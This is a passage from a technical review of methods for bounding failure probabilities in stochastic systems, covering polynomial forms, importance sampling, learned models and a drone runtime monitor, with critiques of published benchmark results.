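| Robot arm, 100 cycles | mean of x | 268.87 to 268.88 | 268.6 to 270.7 | 268.85 |
| | P(x ≥ 272) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0 |
| | time | 35.8 s | 30.1 s | 143.4 s |
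| Ebola, 25 steps | mean of e | 0.0756 to 0.0757 | −0.058 to 0.184 | 0.0757 |
| | P(e ≥ 0.1) | 0.037 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | time | 10.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Van der Pol, 15 steps | mean of y₃ | 0.427 to 0.432 | 0.409 to 0.451 | 0.429 |
| | P(y₃ ≥ 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 7.21 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | time | 60.8 s | 1.1 s | 2.3 s |
| Cart-pole, 8 steps | mean of x | −0.176 to 0.196 | no result | 0.0076 |
| | P(x ≥ 2) | 0.006 | no result | 0 |
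| | time | 45 s | over 1 hour | 3.5 s |

The intervals for the means are narrow in every model except the cart-pole. The gain over affine forms is largest in the biological models. In a model of honeybees choosing between two nest sites, polynomial forms put the mean number of bees in one group between 241.099 and 241.103, while affine forms put it between 16 and 513. In a model of a biochemical network, the affine ranges are infinite.

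Kofnov and colleagues independently computed the exact mean for the rimless wheel, 1.79159, which lies inside the published interval. They also ran the polynomial-form program on two vehicles not in the original test. For an underwater vehicle, the program bounded the mean of x² between 1.98 and 2.03, and the exact value is 2.003. For an aircraft model, it bounded the mean height between 1.4306 and 1.4315, and a simulation gave 1.4311.

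The tail bounds are much looser. The Ebola bound is more than 100 times the simulated frequency, and the Van der Pol bound is nearly 300 times. Part of the reason is that an inequality such as Chebyshev's must hold even for the worst distribution with a given variance. At five standard deviations from the mean, it gives a bound of 0.04, whereas the probability under a normal distribution is about 3 in 10 million. The polynomial contains far more information about the distribution's shape, but the inequality does not use it.

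Polynomial forms took longer than affine forms on six of the eight models and longer than simulation on six, even though the simulations ran in Python, which is usually much slower than C++. The models are also easier than they appear. In four of them, only the starting state is random, so the number of noise symbols never grows. Only the wheel and arm models run for more than 25 steps. The wheel model multiplies its old state by 0.75 at each step, so early disturbances fade, and the arm model mostly adds up independent moves.

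### The robot arm again

On the arm, the affine method's bound of 0.01 is far worse than the 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ that Bouissou and colleagues reported for the same method in 2016. The main reason is that the upper limit on the computed mean rose from 268.9 in 2016 to 270.7 in 2020, which cut its distance to the threshold of 272 from 3.1 to 1.3. If the other 2016 constants stay the same, the shorter distance raises Bernstein's bound to about 0.05. The 2020 paper does not explain why the upper limit rose. Polynomial forms improve on the 2016 affine bound by a factor of about 9, compared with a factor of 140,000 for the 2020 affine bound.

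The affine method also seems to do worse on other models than it did in 2016. The earlier program gave an upper bound of 0.07 on the probability that the rimless wheel had stopped at step 1,000, while the bound in the new table is 0.61 at step 2,000. The earlier program also analyzed a cart-pole model in less than a second. The versions of these models may differ, but the 2020 comparison probably makes affine forms look weaker than they are.

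A more serious problem is that the guaranteed interval for the arm's mean excludes both the exact mean and the paper's own simulated mean. Chance cannot explain the gap. The final position has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the average of 100,000 runs should usually fall within 0.003 of the true mean. Kofnov and colleagues also got a mean of 268.853 from a million runs.

The mean for this model can be worked out by hand. The ten nominal moves, repeated 100 times, take the arm from its starting point to 268.790. The random errors in the angles add 0.062 on average, because they shorten the backward moves more than the forward ones. The mean is therefore 268.852, so the published interval is wrong for the model as published.

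The error is harmless for the query about 272, because a mean that is too high shortens the distance to the threshold and makes the bound larger, but it would make the bound too small for a low threshold. The bound of 7 × 10⁻⁸ fits Bernstein's inequality with M near 0.1. That value of M leaves out the arm's starting offset, as the 2016 calculation did, and the bound holds for the same reason as the 2016 figure.

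### The missing comparison with p-boxes

Affine forms are the only other method with guaranteed bounds in the 2020 test. A reviewer of the paper considered this too narrow and asked for a comparison with p-boxes. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replied that p-boxes scale poorly in the problems they had in mind. The reviewer accepted this and raised the score to marginally above the acceptance threshold. The summary review supported acceptance, as long as the final version adequately discussed the paper's limitations.

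The reply is convincing for the arm, which has thousands of random inputs, but less so for the Ebola and honeybee models, which have only five each. Cutting each of the five inputs into ten pieces would give 100,000 combinations, as many as the simulation runs. P-boxes had given tighter bounds than affine forms on two of three small problems in 2016, so they might have done well here too, but the published paper does not test this.

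### Events that never occurred in simulation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that in many cases their method bounds the probability of an event that never occurred in the simulations. This is true of 11 of the 14 events in the full table. When an event never occurs, the simulations alone give a 95% confidence limit of 3 in 100,000 on its probability, and only the arm's bound is below that. The other ten bounds range from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.12, or about 17 to 4,000 times the statistical limit. In the Ebola model, the guaranteed bound on the probability that the infected fraction is at most 0.05 is 0.03, and 100 simulations without the event would have given a 95% limit of the same size.

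Requiring more confidence barely changes the comparison. If the procedure may err only once in a million experiments, the limit from 100,000 clean runs rises to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, still below all ten of those bounds. The guaranteed bounds, however, are certain given the model, so an unlucky sample or a poor random-number generator cannot invalidate them. For most of these events, an engineer who can accept a tiny chance of error would learn more from the simulations. The arm is the only case in which the guaranteed bound is also smaller than the limit from simulation.

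## Learned models and sampling methods for rare failures, 2012 to 2026

Plain simulation spends nearly all its runs on cases in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling makes failures common and then reweights the results. If p is the density of the inputs in the model and q is the density used for sampling, a failing run with inputs x counts as its weight instead of as 1:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

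The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs. If an input is ten times as likely under q as under p, its run has a weight of one tenth. On average, the estimate equals the true probability if q can produce every failure that p can.

A system that fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 4 has a failure probability P of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. With N plain samples, the relative error is √((1 − P)/(NP)), so an error of 10% takes about 3.2 million samples. Sampling can instead use a normal distribution centered on 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. About half the samples x then exceed 4, and each of these has weight exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.000335 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. If safe samples count as 0, the average squared weight is about 5.5P², so the relative error is √(4.5/N) and 450 samples are enough for 10%.

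### Choosing the sampling distribution

The ideal q is the distribution of the inputs in failing runs. Every sample would then fail and have weight P, so a single run would give the exact answer. But writing down that distribution requires knowing P. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match to it within a simple family, such as normal distributions with an adjustable center. It works in rounds because the first samples rarely include a failure.

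In the example, the first round draws from the standard normal and keeps the largest tenth of the samples, which average about 1.76. The second round draws from a normal centered at that average. The largest tenth now lie above 3.04, and their weighted average is about 3.32, which becomes the center for the third round. About a quarter of the third round's samples exceed 4, and their weighted average, 4.23, is the final center. Sampling from a normal centered at 4.23 takes about 450 samples for a 10% error, the same as with a center of 4.

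In *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) used the cross-entropy method to find failures rather than estimate their probability. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, which polynomial forms cannot handle. They chose new inputs using a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to violating a requirement. On a set of benchmarks, their method found violations faster and more consistently than the other search methods they tried. In *Cross entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) used cross-entropy to estimate the probabilities of rare events.

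A search for failures can stop at one violation, but a probability estimate has to account for all of them. If the system also failed below −4, the true probability would double. A normal distribution centered on 4 produces a sample below −4 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 450 samples would still give an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The error calculated from the spread of the weights would be 10%, but the estimate would be half the true value.

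When the weights of failing samples are bounded, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality can limit how far the true probability exceeds the estimate. In the one-sided problem, no failing sample can weigh more than 0.000335. With 450 samples and 95% confidence, the true probability is therefore at most about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ above the estimate. In the two-sided problem, a sample below −4 would weigh more than 10 billion, so the inequality gives a bound too loose to be useful.

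### Tests on autonomous systems

A vehicle simulation draws new disturbances at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all the steps. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 200 steps, the weight is about 190 million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by letting the sampling distribution depend on the system's current state. Two small neural networks use the state to compute the center and spread of the distribution for the next disturbance. During training, a smooth score replaces the yes-or-no test for failure, so that the networks also learn from near misses.

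They tested the method on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 samples each. The table gives the average error relative to a reference value from 10 million plain runs.

| System | Failure probability | Steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
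| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy version, which used the same distribution at every step regardless of the state, sampled falls in only one direction, so its estimates were about half the reference value, as in the two-sided example. The state-dependent version pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it sampled falls in both directions. The 6% error is about as small as this test could detect, because 10 million plain runs contain only about 196 pendulum failures, which gives the reference value an error of about 7%.

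In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues used a normalizing flow, which is a learned, reversible transformation between a complicated distribution and a simple one, usually a standard normal. They trained the flow on the outcomes of simulated runs, then ran importance sampling in the space of the simple distribution. Sinha and colleagues had already combined flows with rare-event sampling in neural bridge sampling (2020).

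The new method did best on a race car drifting around a corner, where its cross-entropy version underestimated the failure probability by 4%. For a wheeled robot, the estimate was 46% too high. For an F-16 pulling out of a dive, it was 61% too low, although ordinary cross-entropy sampling did worse, with an estimate near zero. The 20 repeats on the F-16 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, so close agreement between repeats is weak evidence of accuracy.

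These failures were also fairly common, with probabilities between 0.4% and 0.7%. The million F-16 runs used to train the flow should contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give the probability with a relative error of about 1.5%. The method could be more useful for failures too rare to appear in the training runs. But its samples come from the flow, not from new simulations, so any error in the flow's tails directly affects the estimate.

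### What each approach needs

Importance sampling needs a simulator and the densities of its random inputs, but not the simulator's formulas, so the controller can switch modes, saturate or contain any neural network. A guaranteed bound from polynomial forms needs a smooth update rule and inputs with bounded support.

A poor polynomial-form analysis usually gives a bound too large to be useful, while a sampling distribution that misses a kind of failure can make the system look safer than it is. For the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.0625, about 2,000 times the true value. An unlucky choice of samples cannot invalidate this bound, but an error in the program can, and the robot arm's incorrect mean suggests that this is a practical concern.

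### A forecast model fitted to flight data

None of the eight benchmarks in the 2020 paper contains a neural network. The "Laub-Loomis Network" benchmark is a network of molecules, and the cart-pole's controller is a fixed weighted sum of four state variables. The Ebola model is the closest to a learned model, because its parameters come from an outbreak in Congo.

Sankaranarayanan gives a clearer example of a learning-enabled system in his 2020 book chapter. It forecasts the path of a small fixed-wing drone from its recent positions and velocities. The data are GPS readings taken every 0.18 seconds over three hours of test flights, or about 60,000 readings. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, gives this rule for the eastward velocity v, where h is 0.18 seconds:

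v(t + h) = 1.923v(t) − 0.923v(t − h) + w

In other words, each change in velocity is about 92% of the previous one, plus an error w with a standard deviation of 0.057. The model has similar equations for the other directions and for errors in position.

The example query is whether x + y, the sum of the two horizontal coordinates, reaches 165 after 20 steps, or 3.6 seconds. Because the model is linear, an affine form is enough. The form has 88 noise symbols and gives a mean for x + y between 65.85 and 65.86 and a variance between 78.95 and 78.96. In 10,000 simulations, the mean was 65.84 and the variance 78.76. By Bernstein's inequality, the probability of reaching 165 is at most 9.6 × 10⁻⁴.

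The threshold is more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, so the bound is loose. Bernstein's inequality also needs a maximum size for each error, but the chapter describes the errors as unknown distributions with given means and standard deviations. Using only those means and standard deviations, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.008, still assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

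The model is intended for a monitor that runs during flight and bounds the probability of entering an unsafe region, such as a no-fly zone or the space near a building. The *Predictive Runtime Monitoring Project* web page describes this as ongoing research funded by the US National Science Foundation and a research center on unmanned aircraft. A linear model suits the task because the current state changes only the mean of the forecast. The weights on the noise symbols stay the same, so a monitor could compute them before takeoff and avoid the growing workload that worried the NeurIPS reviewer.

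The guarantee applies to the fitted equations. If the test flights were in light wind, the standard deviations and the bound will be too small for a storm. Even in the same weather, 60,000 readings give little information about errors that occur less than once in 20,000 readings, by the 3/N rule.

### Neural networks in the loop

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, called the activation. Polynomial forms handle the sums directly, and the Taylor rule covers smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at zero, so the Taylor rule does not cover it. If the input to a ReLU never changes sign, the output is either always zero or always the input itself, and the missing derivative does not matter.

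The obstacle is the Taylor rule. A polynomial form can still enclose ReLU, since ReLU(z) always lies within z/2 + [0, 0.5] for z between −1 and 1. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give no rule for building such a form, and its error interval would be wide.

Smoothness does not guarantee a useful result either. The third-order expansion of tanh around zero is z − z³/3. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the remainder is at most about 0.011. For inputs between −2 and 2, Taylor's theorem only limits it to about 2.7, although tanh always stays between −1 and 1. The polynomials can also be very large. With 42 noise symbols, as in the turning vehicle's 20-step form, a polynomial of degree three can have 14,190 terms, and the analysis would need one such polynomial for every unit in the network. A network that mixes all its inputs would also link most of the symbols, which makes the Chernoff-Hoeffding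 and Bernstein inequalities much less useful.

### Later work with polynomials and moments

In *Universal Learning of Stochastic Dynamics for Exact Belief Propagation*, Amorese and Lahijanian (2025) choose a learned model that is easy to calculate with, so they don't have to approximate it. They rescale the state so that every variable lies between 0 and 1, then use data to fit one polynomial for the density of the starting state and another for the density of the next state given the current one. At each step, the method multiplies the second polynomial by the current density and integrates over the current state. The result is again a polynomial, so the calculation is exact. Integrating this polynomial over a box of unsafe states gives the failure probability without a concentration inequality.

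In this method, each step passes only a density to the next, much as the 2020 reviewer wanted, and the polynomial grows with the number of state variables but not with the number of steps. A full polynomial of degree three in each of 12 variables has nearly 17 million coefficients. "Exact" refers to the fitted model, and the method gives no error interval for the difference between that model and the real system.

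Kofnov and colleagues tried the 2020 program on eleven models. It could handle only five, mainly because it does not accept logarithms or unbounded noise. Tao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a way to tighten the kind of bound the program computes. Their paper, *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities*, cites the 2016 affine-form paper and bounds rounding errors with an inequality like the fourth-moment version of Chebyshev's, but with any power n in place of the fourth.

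Their program tries several values of n, up to 36, and keeps the best result. It finished all 78 polynomial benchmarks, while PAF, an earlier tool that divides distributions into intervals, timed out on 56. High moments can give much tighter bounds on tail probabilities. For the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least 4 from its mean, the bound falls from 0.0625 at n = 2 to 0.00047 at n = 16, compared with a true value of 0.00006. The 2020 paper also allows any even moment, but this takes more computation.

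### When the assumed distributions are wrong

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that assumptions such as normal noise are approximations at best. These assumptions often become less valid for higher moments and in the tails, both of which the method uses. This could lead to false confidence in a forecast or a control strategy.

If the normal variable's standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the probability that it exceeds 4 is 4.4 times higher. If the variable instead follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the assumed mean and variance, the probability is 0.0018, or 56 times higher. Importance sampling under the normal assumption would not detect this increase, however many samples it used. Chebyshev's bound of 0.0625 still holds for the t distribution because it uses only the variance. Bounds from higher moments may not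 hold, because they depend on more of the assumed shape.

The paper proposes two remedies. One is a sensitivity analysis, which would measure how the conclusions change when the distributions change slightly. The other is to work with families of distributions whose means, variances and higher moments are uncertain. The authors consider polynomial forms highly suited to the second, since a polynomial's mean can still be bounded when a moment is known only to lie within a range. In the turning vehicle's first step, the average of w₃² is 0.01. If it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.02, the polynomial's mean would lie between 0.717 and 0.721, and the error interval would be added as before.

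The 2020 paper leaves both remedies to future work. The 2016 method had already partly provided the second, since it stores an interval for each moment instead of a single number. The later methods of Kofnov and colleagues and of Tao and colleagues still start from fully specified distributions.

Neither remedy, as the paper describes it, covers disturbances that depend on one another, as gusts of wind do from one moment to the next. If every pair among 100 disturbances of equal variance has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their sum is almost 11 times what it would be if they were independent.
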